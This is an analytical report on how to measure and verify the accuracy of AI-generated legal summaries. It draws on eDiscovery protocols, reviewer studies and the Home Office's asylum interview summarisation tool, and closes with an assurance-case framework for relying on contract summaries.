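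Berman and colleagues suggest that the existing agreement between the parties in *Schulte* may explain the difference. The agreement in *James v. Cerebras Systems* is much stricter. Authors are suing Cerebras over the books it allegedly used to train its language models, and in July the court approved the parties' rules for using AI to select documents. A party that uses AI this way must disclose the model, its version and every prompt, and must report any change to a prompt within three business days. It must also sample the discarded documents at 95% confidence with a 2-point margin of error, according to eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026). Twigger explains that the parties must confer and correct the problem if elusion exceeds 3%.

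Even with this wording, the parties could still disagree about the sample size. A margin of 2 points requires 2,401 documents under the cautious assumption, but only about 280 if the parties assume elusion will be around 3%. Lawyers who apply the rule to summaries should specify how many to check and how many failures they will allow.

The *Cerebras* agreement also requires checks for hallucination and "oversummarization", so it comes closer than the other orders to covering the errors that matter in summaries. But all three cases concern finding documents, and the error rates they tolerate cannot be applied to summaries. A search with 75% recall misses a quarter of the responsive documents, which may be acceptable when many of them contain much the same information. A department could not use that reasoning to defend a tool that left a deciding fact out of a quarter of its asylum summaries.

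### Why summaries are harder to mark

Someone has to decide what counts as a failure, whatever the sample size. In *Legalweek’s GenAI mock courtroom may be the warning nobody heeded*, Cameron (2026) criticized an industry conference's mock ruling that accepted generative AI review because of its recall and precision. Measured recall and precision depend heavily on who marks the sample.

Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalyzed a test of aiR on 45,004 documents from opioid litigation. An expert reviewed a random sample of 1,000 and marked only 73 as responsive. The tool found 64 of these, a recall of 87.7% (95% confidence interval 77.9% to 94.2%). The original study reported a recall of 64.4% for Relativity's older software.

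Most of that difference came from the decisions of a team of junior lawyers. Under the older method, a document counted as found only if they also marked it responsive, and they rejected 34% of the documents that the expert accepted. Without their decisions, the older software's recall was 97.2%, although lawyers would then have had to produce many more irrelevant documents.

Cormack and Grossman measure agreement by dividing the number of documents that both reviewers mark as responsive by the number that at least one of them does. In the earlier studies they cite, agreement between different professional reviewers was between 0.16 and 0.35. One expert who marked the same documents twice scored only 0.60 to 0.81.

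Marking a summary is harder than deciding whether an email is responsive. The marker has to read the whole source, work out which facts the summary needed, notice any that are missing, check its statements and judge whether each error could affect the decision. Markers can disagree with each other at each step, or change their own minds, as the physician in the study by Fox and colleagues did.

Suppose two lawyers mark the same 200 summaries and each fails ten, but they have only five failures in common. Each lawyer reports a failure rate of 5%. The rate is 2.5% if we count only the summaries that both failed, and 7.5% if we count those that at least one failed. Checking more summaries would not settle which figure is right.

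Ahmadia and colleagues recommend that reviewers first mark documents without knowing how the software classified them, then look at the disagreements and record any change of mind. Reviewers have to see a summary to judge it, but they can read the source first and list the facts the summary must contain. A fluent summary is then less likely to influence what they think matters. Two lawyers can make separate lists, agree on a final version and mark the summary against it. This at least doubles the reading time for every summary in the sample.

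## What human review catches and what it costs

Organizations that use AI summaries usually promise that a person will check them, but this promise means little unless they also specify what the checker does. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a law firm's written policy required lawyers to verify AI output independently, yet one of its lawyers filed documents with invented material. Williams (2026) points out in *From Process to Evidence* that the policy did not specify how much checking the tool and the task required.

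### Three ways to check a summary

A reviewer can judge whether the summary is plausible by reading it alone, compare its statements with the passages it cites, or read the whole source. The table shows which errors a careful reviewer could find in each way, using as an example the shop lease with its break right in clause 14.

| Error in the summary | Reading only the summary | Opening the cited clauses | Reading the whole lease |
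|---|---|---|---|
| The tenant may leave on "31 February 2028" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The landlord, not the tenant, may end the lease | Unlikely | Yes | Yes |
| The break date is a year late | Unlikely | Only if the reviewer also looks up the Start Date | Yes |
| The vacant possession condition is missing | Unlikely | Yes, because clause 14 contains it | Yes |
| The whole break right is missing | Only if the reviewer expected one | No, because no statement refers to it | Yes |

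A reviewer who opens the cited clauses can therefore find an omission only if the missing words are close to something the summary mentions. Williams argues that to find an omission, a reviewer has to "redo the work the tool was meant to perform". This is true of any omission the reviewer did not anticipate, but it is slightly too strong as a general claim, because a lawyer who knows what to look for can search the lease for "break" or "terminate" without reading all of it.

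*LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) asked four practicing lawyers how they review a colleague's answer about a contract. One compares each sentence with the relevant part of the contract. Another clicks through the citations, then checks that the answer has not missed anything on the topic elsewhere in the contract. Checking for omissions can take longer than all the other steps, and a busy reviewer can skip it without anyone noticing.

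Reviewers may also check only some of the statements. In *More Claims, Less Evidence*, Bańka and Chudziak (2026) model how much a clean spot check reveals about the whole text. A fixed number of checks reveals less as the text gets longer, and is especially weak evidence when errors are sparse. Suppose one summary in five contains a single false statement. If a reviewer picks 10 of a summary's 40 statements at random and finds them all correct, the chance that the summary contains an error falls only from 20% to about 16%. If the summary has 100 statements, the chance falls only to about 18%. The check hardly changes the chance that the summary omits something from elsewhere in the source.

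### The verification-value paradox

Joshua Yuvaraj, who teaches law at the University of Auckland, argues in *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) that checking AI output often uses up the time AI saves. The argument starts from the premise that generative AI has no built-in connection to the facts, so any output may be wrong, even from a product made for lawyers. The paper's evidence includes the Stanford study of legal research tools.

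The next premise, that users cannot see how a model reached its output, matters less for summaries than for other legal work, because a reviewer can compare a summary with its source without knowing how the model wrote it.

In the commentary *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), Yuvaraj concludes that lawyers' duties of honesty and integrity require them to "exhaustively verify" whatever a model produces. The ABA's Opinion 512 requires less, since it allows a lawyer who has tested a tool to leave some contracts unread.

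The final premise is that verification becomes more important as the stakes rise. A passage of Yuvaraj's paper, quoted in LLRX's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii*, defines the net value of AI as the efficiency gain minus the cost of checking the output for accuracy, completeness and relevance. He hypothesizes that any gain in efficiency will bring a correspondingly greater cost of verification, so that the net value is often negligible. The premises explain why lawyers have to check the output, but showing that checking takes as long as the tool saves would require measurements.

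Some errors also survive the check. If we include their cost, a summary is worthwhile only if

> *S* > *V* + *r* × *L*

where *S* is the time the summary saves, *V* is the time spent verifying it, *r* is the chance that a material error survives, and *L* is the cost of that error, converted into time.

Suppose a lawyer needs summaries of two 100-page depositions, one from a minor witness and one from the witness on whom a settlement depends. *Judging AI* (2025), an article by a US federal judge, gives a common estimate that an experienced lawyer or paralegal needs an hour to summarize 25 pages. At that rate, each summary would take 240 minutes by hand. Suppose also that using the model takes five minutes of the lawyer's time, checking the cited passages takes 40, and reading the whole transcript against the summary takes 210. A missed error about the minor witness leads to an hour of extra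 work, while one about the key witness costs $100,000, or 20,000 minutes of a lawyer's time at $300 an hour. We assume that 5% of summaries still contain a material error after the cited passages are checked, and 1% after the full reading.

| Minutes | Minor witness, cited passages opened | Key witness, cited passages opened | Key witness, whole transcript read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time saved | 235 | 235 | 235 |
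| Verification | 40 | 40 | 210 |
| Expected cost of surviving errors | 3 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Net gain | 192 | −805 | −175 |

The summary saves more than three hours for the minor witness, but for the key witness the shorter check loses more than it saves, and even the full reading results in a loss.

These figures assume that someone would otherwise have written a summary by hand. An official who would only have read the transcript saves much less, and a full check requires reading the transcript anyway. In the Home Office's asylum pilot, the tool saved about 23 minutes per case, so a check longer than that would have canceled the gain.

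### Replies to the paradox

*GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), an article in the Canadian legal magazine *Slaw*, replies to Yuvaraj that AI creates no new duty, because lawyers already verify junior colleagues' memos and summaries. It also argues that editing a mediocre draft is faster than starting from a blank page, and that Yuvaraj offers no time-and-motion data.

Reviewing a model's summary differs from reviewing a junior colleague's. A partner who checks a junior's deposition summary usually relies on the junior having read the whole transcript. If a model wrote the summary, the partner may be the first person to read any of the transcript. Reviewers are also better at correcting what a draft contains than at noticing what it lacks. A lawyer with more than 30 years in practice argued in a comment on the article that the burden of verification comes as much from what AI omits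 as from what it includes.

Slaw's strongest objection is that people make mistakes too. In the calculation for the key witness, we added 200 minutes to the model's summary for surviving errors but none to the paralegal's. If the paralegal's summary also had a 1% chance of a material error, the 200 minutes would cancel out and using the model would save 25 minutes. The result depends on how often people's summaries contain material errors, which law firms seldom measure.

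A firm can also reduce the work of verification by testing the tool first and then checking less of its output, as Opinion 512 allows. Williams doubts that lawyers can do this well, partly because the documents or the model may change after the test. He also argues that statistical methods do not apply to generated documents, because each is a particular piece of writing and not a sample from a fixed population. That is fair for a single legal brief but too pessimistic for 5,000 similar contracts summarized with the same model and prompt, because the firm can sample those summaries at random.

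### How well reviewers catch errors

Williams notes that existing studies measure how often legal AI fails, but not how likely someone is to catch the failure. The closest test with legally trained people involves recommendations, not summaries. For *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues built a tool for the Superior Court of Los Angeles, which must decide many debt claims that the defendant never answers. The tool assesses whether each file meets seven legal requirements, such as proof of the last payment date, and quotes the evidence.

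Sixty-six law students each reviewed 12 cases after 80 minutes of training. They all had the full files, which averaged about 55 pages, and a checklist of the requirements. They did half of the reviews with the tool's recommendations and half without. With the tool, students were correct about 5 percentage points more often, averaged across requirements, and took 26% less time.

Each group had 89 chances to spot an unmet requirement in the files. Students with the tool spotted 75. Students without it spotted 67, missing about a quarter of the defects even though they had the source and a checklist. The ten-minute limit per case explains some of the misses, because the software marked unfinished items as satisfied. Court staff have only about four minutes per case. In a sample of 92 requests for judgment, the researchers found six with defects serious enough to bar judgment, and the court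 had granted all six.

The students caught most of the tool's mistakes, but they accepted some wrong recommendations on points that unaided students got right. They still gained more from following correct advice than they lost from following wrong advice. A free-form summary would probably be harder to check, because it could silently skip a requirement, while this tool had to give an answer on every one.

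The largest experiment with judges, *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026), measured productivity. It randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges to receive an AI assistant with training on how to use it, the assistant with only general technology training, or no assistant. In a district with a typical share of judges in the first group, courts resolved an estimated 6.3% more cases, and appeals fell slightly. Training on the assistant shifted judges toward tasks such as summarizing and improving text, and away from open-ended legal questions, whose answers take more work to verify. The results are encouraging, but appeals are a poor measure of omissions, since a party who never learns that the judge missed a fact has no reason to appeal on that ground.

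Researchers have planted errors in summaries, but in everyday tasks rather than legal work. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), participants summarized an article with help from a model instructed to introduce mistakes. For example, it changed a statement that sneezing flushes out particulates to say cells instead. The researchers counted how many mistakes remained in the participants' summaries. The study had 77 participants and two other tasks, according to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026). Those who relied too heavily on the model often skipped the initial reading and copied whole paragraphs, and they sometimes accepted false information despite hesitating. A lawyer who reads the summary before the source could easily fall into the same habits.

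Expert reviewers also disagree about what is acceptable. *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) reports two attorneys' ratings of 100 one-sentence summaries of legal complaints. Both attorneys considered 58 ready to publish, and at least one considered 91 ready, so they disagreed about 33.

### Whether summaries change decisions

Nielsen and colleagues also tested how summaries affect readers who have the source. They gave 206 law students three complaints, with or without a one-sentence summary and highlighting of the words that had most influenced the model. The students answered factual questions and judged whether the plaintiff should win. The summaries did not change the students' speed or the measured quality of their work, but highlighting alone cut their time by 30%. The model that wrote the summaries was older than today's chatbots. The researchers used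 only summaries that both attorneys had approved, so the experiment does not show how a faulty summary would affect readers.

Readers fare worse when the summary replaces the source. Shostak, Wintz and Petkovsek (2026), in *Law or Flaw*, gave undergraduate criminal justice students either an excerpt from a judgment or an AI summary of it, and asked both groups the same questions. Students with the summary could not answer correctly or fully because the summary lacked the case's nuance and depth. The students were not lawyers, but the assignment was typical for their course.

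Most evidence that summaries change choices comes from consumers. UC San Diego reports an experiment in which 70 people read either product reviews or AI summaries of them. Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases and were more willing to buy than those who read the reviews. The researchers chose summaries that sharply changed the tone, for example from negative to positive, so the effect of an ordinary summary is probably smaller.

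Readers may distrust AI summaries and still be influenced by them without noticing. In *First Impressions* (2026), participants said they preferred other users' reviews to AI summaries, but the summaries influenced them more than the reviews did about twice as often as they recognized. If lawyers and officials behave similarly, warning them that AI makes mistakes will not help much. An official could instead use the source to write down a provisional view of the main issues before opening the summary, although this takes up some of the time saved.

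### Links from statements to their sources

A link beside each statement saves the reviewer from searching for the source passage. Nielsen and colleagues describe an earlier study in which two legal editors checked one-sentence summaries of complaints. Highlighting the words that had most influenced the model reduced their average time from 148 to 83 seconds, while highlighting words that also appeared in the summary made no difference. The study had only two editors and did not measure accuracy, so it cannot show whether the faster checks were as good.

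The federal judge in *Judging AI* used links in this way after a trial over Texas election law that produced more than 5,000 pages of transcript. The judge asked a tool to summarize testimony about curbside voting, then used the summary as a starting point for finding the relevant passages. When the summary seemed shallow, the judge clicked a link for more detail. The judge still thought an intern's more focused summary would have been better for a draft opinion, and warned that judges can become anchored to an AI response.

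The linked passage has to be short and relevant. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) reports a study with eight participants, who often went back to keyword searches when the supporting passages were inadequate. The participants also found long passages hard to interpret, even when every part was needed. A link to a two-page clause may therefore save the reviewer little time.

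A link can also make readers trust a claim it doesn't support. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and some random. Citations increased trust even when they were random, and trust was lower among participants who checked them. The answers were not about law, but a partner who sees a page number after every sentence may assume that someone has checked the references.

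*Attributable by Construction* (2026) describes a system that guarantees a link for every sentence, and lists ways the linked passage can still fail to support the sentence. The model may misread the passage, or add the wrong name or date when it rewrites a claim to stand alone. The software may also link to another place where the same words occur, or merge two claims that differ slightly. In a deposition, a link might lead to the lawyer's question, "Was it his van?", instead of the witness's answer.

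Links help with omissions only if the software also shows which parts of the source have no links. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) tested a display that links claims to evidence and lets users inspect whether the summary covers the relevant sources. Users verified summaries more accurately and efficiently with it than with a plain linear layout. A similar display for the lease could show that nothing in the summary comes from clause 14. Since most of a long lease will have no links, the lawyer would still have to decide which unlinked clauses to read.

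### A prototype for reviewing depositions

The deposition tool by Farzi and colleagues is meant to show the reviewer what a summary leaves out. It compares the summary with a list of facts that a model has extracted from the transcript and marks each fact as fully present, partly present or missing. For a partly present fact, it also explains which part the summary lacks.

A lawyer can use the tool to choose between two summaries, such as a concise and a comprehensive one. It shows them side by side, marking shared facts in green and using blue or yellow for facts found in only one. It also lists facts that both omit. Clicking a citation opens the supporting lines of the transcript.

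The tool can also help a lawyer correct a single summary. It shows the transcript, the summary and suggested corrections side by side. It rates each citation separately for accuracy, coverage and sufficiency, which tells the lawyer more than a single "supported" or "unsupported" label would. For example, the citation for the unsupported words "life insurance policy" passes on accuracy and coverage but fails on sufficiency.

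Farzi and colleagues present the tool as a demonstration. They report no trial with lawyers, no measure of how many errors users find or how long users take, and no test of whether the list of facts is complete. The prototype used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write the summaries and the smaller Claude 3 Haiku to evaluate them, and newer models would probably do both better. Nextpoint, which employs one of the researchers, supported the work with a gift.

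The list could make some omissions much easier to find, because the lawyer can check a specific missing fact instead of searching the transcript for anything the summary left out. But a long transcript may produce hundreds of facts, most of which a good summary should leave out. Farzi and colleagues plan to let lawyers mark the vital ones, which would shorten the list but require them to know what matters. The list can also share the summary's mistakes. If the summary omits a witness's retraction and the model that extracts the facts misses it too, the tool won't show it as missing.

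## The Home Office's asylum interview summaries

Someone who claims asylum in the UK has to show a well-founded fear of persecution in their own country. A Home Office caseworker decides the claim largely on what the claimant said at interview and what is known about the country. The interview transcript can run to 50 pages or more. In April 2026 the Home Office began giving all its asylum caseworkers a tool that summarizes these transcripts with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

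The Home Office developed the tool, Asylum Case Summarisation, with the company Methods Analytics, according to Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026). Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organization, campaigns to ban AI in immigration decisions. It has uncovered much of what the public knows about the tool, so many of the figures since the pilot come from an opponent or from documents the department released only on request.

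### The 2024 pilot

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes two eight-week trials at the same two offices, one in May and June 2024 and the other in September and October. In the first, 60 caseworkers had the summaries and 15 did not. In the second, 45 had them and 15 did not. The caseworkers logged their own cases, 334 with the tool and 95 without it.

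Caseworkers with the tool reviewed a transcript 23 minutes (32%) faster on average, which implies that a review took about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 with one. Angela Eagle, then a Home Office minister, publicly claimed a cut of nearly a third, according to Byline Times (2025). The estimate is fairly rough because caseworkers reported their own times and the Home Office chose the two offices for their availability.

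Technical specialists checked every summary before a caseworker could use it. They removed 9% for being inaccurate or missing information, and those cases went ahead without a summary. The pilot therefore tested the tool together with a full human check, and the caseworkers never saw the summaries most likely to mislead them.

The 23 minutes saved also leave out the specialists' time. If a specialist needed 72 minutes to check a summary against its transcript, the check would take about three times the time the caseworker saved.

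To find out whether the tool affected decisions, the Home Office used its usual quality assurance system to review a sample of decisions from both groups. Reviewers upheld a similar proportion in each group and attributed none of the failures to the tool. This is mildly reassuring about summaries that a specialist has already approved, although a small sample could miss a modest effect. It is little evidence about summaries that nobody has checked. The numbers were also too small to test fully whether outcomes changed for particular groups of claimants.

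The evaluation reports that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries. *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a briefing from Open Rights Group and SOAS University of London (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), describes this as 23% of caseworkers. The percentage appears to come from a survey that 26 people answered after the first trial, so it would represent six people. Only six of the 45 users in the second trial responded, and the Home Office excluded their answers.

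In the same survey, 77% of respondents said the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42% thought it gave them the right amount of information. Some caseworkers said in interviews that they saved little time because the summary did not show where in the transcript its information came from. The designers had left out references to keep the pilot technically simple, so a caseworker who doubted a sentence had to search up to 50 pages for the answer it was based on.

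The Home Office also interviewed 11 users, and none of them felt that the summaries had influenced their decisions. This is weak evidence that the summaries had no influence, because people often don't notice such influence, as the experiment with AI summaries of product reviews showed.

The evaluation recommended fixing the tool's limitations before a full rollout, monitoring its accuracy closely in the early stages and evaluating it fully afterwards.

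### The 203 checked summaries

Between April and July 2026, the Home Office's subject-matter experts checked 203 summaries from the live system. The department disclosed the results in response to a freedom of information request. Sam Illingworth, who writes a newsletter about AI, discussed them in October in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* on theslowai. According to Illingworth, 139 passed and 45 failed, which leaves 19 unexplained. In a second review, 30 of 56 summaries failed.

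The failure rate depends on how one treats the 19 and the second review:

| Method of counting | Failures | Failure rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First review, all summaries | 45 of 203 | 22% | 17% to 28% |
| First review, known results only | 45 of 184 | 24% | 19% to 31% |
| Second review, as a share of all summaries | 30 of 203 | 15% | 11% to 20% |

If all 19 unexplained summaries had failed, the rate in the first review would be 32%.

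The confidence intervals are valid only if the experts picked the summaries at random. If they looked for cases that seemed likely to cause trouble, the rate across all summaries could be well below 22%. If they picked short, simple interviews, it could be higher.

The second review is hard to interpret. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* quotes the campaigners' figures of 22% for the first review and 15% for the second. The campaigners seem to have calculated the 15% by dividing the 30 failures by all 203 summaries. This is the final failure rate only if the second review covered every summary that failed the first and its results replaced the earlier ones.

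In that case, the second review must have reversed at least 15 of the 45 failures, because at most 11 of the 26 summaries it passed could have come from outside that group. The Home Office's experts would have disagreed about at least a third of the failures. If the second review covered only some of the 45, the final rate could be above 15%.

All the rates in the table are higher than the pilot's 9%, but the two tests differ in ways that make a direct comparison unreliable. The experts may have marked more strictly than the pilot's specialists, or the interviews may have been harder to summarize. The Home Office may also have changed the prompt, which it has refused to publish.

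Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published on October 12, objects that the experts checked only 0.3% of the summaries. The group got this figure by dividing 203 by an estimated 70,000 cases processed in those months, which is not a count of summaries. The small share is also less of a problem than it sounds, because a random sample of 203 would be enough to show a failure rate far above one in 20.

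The more serious problem is that the Home Office removed a safeguard that was in place when it found no effect on decisions. In the pilot, a specialist checked every summary and withheld the bad ones. If the group's estimate is roughly right, more than 99% of the summaries in the live system fell outside the sample and had no such check.

### Omissions that cannot fail a summary

The experts' marking rule makes the failure rate even harder to interpret. The experts score a summary for omitted facts but, according to Illingworth, an omission cannot make it fail. Open Rights Group found that the exact procedure for failing a summary was unclear.

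Suppose a claimant says in the interview that the police held him for two days after an opposition rally, and an hour later mentions that they have since issued a warrant for his arrest. A summary that reports the detention but leaves out the warrant contains nothing false. Under this rule it would lose marks but still pass, although the warrant may be the best evidence that he would be in danger if he returned.

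The specialists in the pilot removed summaries for missing information, so the later rule is more lenient about omissions. The reported failure rate is nevertheless higher under the later rule, and counting serious omissions as failures could only raise it.

How much further is unknown, but it could be a lot. The models that Elaraby and Litman tested on Canadian judgments left out important facts far more often than they misstated them, though their rates don't carry over to GPT-4o and asylum interviews. The Home Office could answer this from its own records, because its experts have already scored the omissions.

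Some of the 45 failed summaries may have had mistakes that would not have affected any decision, such as a wrong date for a journey that nobody disputes. But small discrepancies can matter in asylum cases. A caseworker may doubt a claimant who gives one date at interview and another in a written statement, and a wrong date in the summary can make a consistent claimant appear to have done this.

### Whether caseworkers still read the transcript

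The Home Office's main defense is that the summary does not determine the outcome of a case. In a written answer to Parliament on April 28, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, the minister Alex Norris said that caseworkers must read all the evidence in a case before deciding it. He added that quality checks cover whether the caseworker considered every document submitted in support of the claim. If caseworkers follow the rule, the summary only helps orient them, and they should catch many of its false statements.

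Illingworth objects that this is hard to reconcile with the time saving. The Home Office measured the 23 minutes as time spent reviewing the transcript, so Illingworth argues that the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript.

The Home Office designed the tool partly to help caseworkers refamiliarize themselves with a case, and users in the pilot called the summary a refresher. A caseworker who has read the transcript once may save time by using the summary instead of reading it again. People also read faster when they know roughly what is coming.

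The self-reported times in the pilot don't show whether caseworkers with the tool read the whole transcript or skimmed it. These caseworkers reported taking about 49 minutes. A 50-page transcript with 250 words a page has 12,500 words, which takes 50 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. They could therefore have read a transcript of that length once, with little time left to go back over the difficult parts.

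Caseworkers must read all the evidence, but according to Alsherif and Deen, they do not have to compare the AI's output with the original material. A caseworker could comply with the rule by reading the whole transcript, then write the decision two weeks later with the summary open. An error in the summary could still end up in the decision.

At a failure rate of 22%, caseworkers would have to correct nine in ten failed summaries to limit the affected decisions to about 22 in every 1,000. No one has measured how many they actually correct. The law students who reviewed debt claims missed some of the defects even with the full file and a checklist.

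The Home Office's checks on live decisions would probably not reveal faulty summaries. According to Illingworth, the monthly quality check covers whether caseworkers read the evidence, but not the summary. Caseworkers can report bad summaries by email, and sent seven reports in four months. If they had used only 10,000 summaries in that time and 22% were faulty, there would have been 2,200 to report. Caseworkers either rarely noticed the errors or rarely reported them.

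National figures do not show a gain in speed either. According to the campaigners' analysis, reported by the Electronic Immigration Network, monthly initial asylum decisions since April 2026 averaged about 42% fewer than in the same period of 2025, and the average time from interview to decision was 29% longer. Staffing, policy and the mix of claims also affect these figures, so they don't show that the tool slowed decisions. But they don't support a claim that the time saved in the pilot has led to more decisions.

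### The legal opinion for Open Rights Group

In March 2026 Open Rights Group published a legal opinion it had commissioned on the tool and on Asylum Policy Search, a companion tool that searches and summarizes information about countries. The lawyers concluded that the Home Office's use of the tools was likely unlawful. Open Rights Group wants the department to stop using both tools, and the opinion does not bind any court. The lawyers wrote it before the 203 checks, so their evidence on accuracy was mainly the 9% figure from the pilot.

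Caseworkers have to consider all the material facts of a claim. Open Rights Group's lawyers argue that the summary tools can filter out crucial facts because they write new text instead of indexing the transcript. If an error in that text became part of the decision, the claimant could also ask a court to set the decision aside under the English rule on mistakes of fact.

The Home Office would probably reply that the caseworker had read the transcript, so a mistake in the summary did not cause the refusal. The claimant would find this hard to rebut without seeing the summary.

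The lawyers' argument about fairness addresses this difficulty. The Home Office does not show claimants the summaries or tell them that it uses AI, so they cannot correct a mistake before the decision. The department could answer that officials have always made private notes on a file and that claimants can still challenge the reasons for a refusal. But the case for showing claimants a model's summary is stronger than for a caseworker's notes, because the caseworker has read the file and perhaps nobody has compared the summary with the interview.

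Data protection law may offer claimants an easier route. UK law requires organizations to keep personal data accurate and gives people a right to have errors corrected. According to the opinion, denying claimants the chance to correct inaccurate summaries of their own data may breach this law. A claimant who relied on this right would need to know that the summary existed and show that it was wrong, but would not need to show that the error changed the decision.

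The opinion also assesses the Home Office against the government's *AI Playbook*, which tells departments to keep meaningful human control and have the right assurance in place. The Playbook is guidance, not legislation, though the lawyers think it should influence how courts apply the law. According to Alsherif and Deen, the Home Office confirmed in 2026 that it had not followed the Playbook's principles, and its explanation referred to the pilots. The pilots came before the Playbook, which dates from February 2025, but the rollout to all caseworkers began more than a year later.

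The lawyers' most useful criticism of the 9% figure is that the Home Office had not adequately explained what it counted as accurate, how serious the errors were or what standard it was trying to meet. The department has published a failure rate but no reliability requirement to compare it with, so we cannot tell from either 9% or 22% whether the tool is good enough, or how large the remaining assurance gap is.

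### The borders inspector's findings

The Home Office relies on its caseworkers and quality checks to catch errors. Tuckett (2026), in *An inspection of asylum casework*, examined both between June and December 2025. Tuckett is the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, who inspects the Home Office's work and reports to the Home Secretary. The inspectors looked at 102 cases, spent a week at each of three offices and surveyed caseworkers and technical specialists.

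The Home Office aims for at least 75% of its asylum interviews and decisions to reach a set quality score. Its main asylum offices had missed both targets for more than two years. Tuckett attributed the decline partly to managers who focused on productivity, with little or no equivalent emphasis on quality. Rushed recruitment and shortened training also contributed. Staff were unsure who was responsible for quality, and the department had few ways of learning from its mistakes at a senior level.

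These findings don't measure the effect of the summaries, because the inspectors finished their fieldwork before the national rollout. But they weaken the argument that existing checks will contain the tool's errors. A caseworker under pressure to finish more cases has a strong reason to skim a transcript once a summary is available. New caseworkers with little training may also be less able to notice when a summary leaves out something important.

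Poor decisions before the rollout could also be an argument for the tool, if a good summary helps an overworked caseworker notice a fact they would have missed. But the pilot found neither an improvement nor a decline in quality.

The inspector sent the report to the Home Secretary on March 5, 2026, about a month before the rollout began. The Home Office did not publish it until June.

### What the Home Office has disclosed

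Outsiders have struggled to check any of this. On April 20, 2026, a junior minister told Parliament that the department had not yet confirmed whether it would publish its data protection assessment for the tool (Tapp (2026), in *Asylum*). By October, Open Rights Group had obtained the assessments only in redacted form. The Home Office says it has completed equality impact assessments for both tools, but Alsherif and Deen found that it had not published them. The tool was also missing from the public register where government bodies describe the algorithms they use.

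Someone else asked the Home Office for information about how it had evaluated the pilots, and the department refused. In June the Information Commissioner, who rules on such disputes, decided that the department was entitled to withhold the information because it related to the formulation of government policy and had been provided in confidence (ICO, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026). The decision did not assess the quality of the evaluation.

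Anna Turley, who replaced Norris as the responsible minister in July, wrote in August that the department does not specifically tell claimants when it has used AI in considering their claims. She also confirmed that testing of the country information tool had ended, whereas in April the Home Office had said that expert testing was continuing.

In its October report, Open Rights Group called on the Home Office to suspend both tools and help the claimants already affected. It also wants an independent audit of the tools' accuracy in live use, with published results, and an inspection by Tuckett's office. The department had no plans for an independent audit because, according to Illingworth, the tools were "still in early deployment and iteration".

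That reason would be more persuasive if the Home Office had limited the tool to a few offices while it investigated the failures. The department's own evaluation had also recommended monitoring the tool most closely during early deployment.

On October 27 the group published a wider report on AI in the immigration system. Open Rights Group's *New report* describes "near total secrecy" about how officials use AI. Elton's (2026) *AI is creating a 'digital hostile environment', report warns*, published on November 17, covers the spread of AI through the Home Office and the lack of information about its use.

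## What evidence would justify reliance, and who supplies it

The Home Office has not shown how its checks combine to keep wrong summaries out of asylum decisions. In safety-critical industries, engineers often have to write this kind of explanation, called an assurance case, before anyone may use their system. An assurance case would also suit a law firm that wants to rely on summaries.

### How an assurance case works

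*LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes three parts of an assurance case: a claim about the system that is either true or false, evidence made up of facts such as test results, and an argument that explains why the evidence supports the claim. Whoever writes the case divides a broad claim into narrower ones until they can support each with evidence. Manufacturers in fields such as nuclear power, cars and healthcare use these cases to show regulators that they comply with certification standards.

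Many authors draw the case as a tree, with rectangles for claims, parallelograms for arguments and circles for evidence. A hollow diamond marks a claim that still needs support, so a reader can quickly find the gaps.

Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the case. A rebutting defeater is an argument that a claim is false. An undercutting defeater is a fact that weakens the support for a claim, though the claim may still be true. Long cases can be hard to review, and reviewers sometimes check the presentation more than the argument. The case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages, but a case for a contract review could fit on two.

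### A case for 2,000 supply contracts

Suppose a client is buying a manufacturer and wants to know which suppliers could end their contracts early. Its lawyers have read the contracts with suppliers that would be hard to replace, and want to use a model to summarize the termination rights in the other 2,000. Their main claim is:

> No more than 10 of the 2,000 contracts (0.5%) will reach the client with a termination right missing or materially misstated.

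The client agreed to this limit because replacing an ordinary supplier at short notice costs about $15,000, so ten unexpected terminations would cost $150,000. Paying lawyers $300 an hour to spend half an hour on each contract would cost $300,000.

The firm allows two of the ten errors for contracts that never reach the model complete and readable, and the other eight for the summaries. If fewer than 2% of the summaries contain a material error, fewer than 40 are wrong, and reviewers who catch 80% of those will miss no more than about eight.

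| Subclaim | Evidence that would suffice | Evidence usually available |
|---|---|---|
| At most two contracts are missing, incomplete or unreadable | A match between every supplier in the payment records and a contract with its amendments, plus a check of scanned pages against the extracted text | The seller's index and a log showing that the upload finished |
| Fewer than 2% of summaries contain a material error | A random sample of 149 contracts in which lawyers find no material errors | The vendor's score on other documents, or a quick trial on a few familiar contracts |
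| Reviewers catch at least 80% of wrong summaries | A test in which reviewers find all of 14 planted errors, or 21 of 22, without knowing which summaries contain them | A policy that a lawyer reviews every summary |
| The firm retests after any change to the model, the prompt or the kind of document | A log of versions and tests, and a promise from the vendor to announce changes | Release notes, if the vendor publishes them |
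| The firm corrects errors it finds later | A list of who received each summary, and a rehearsal in which staff trace and correct an error | An email address for reporting problems |

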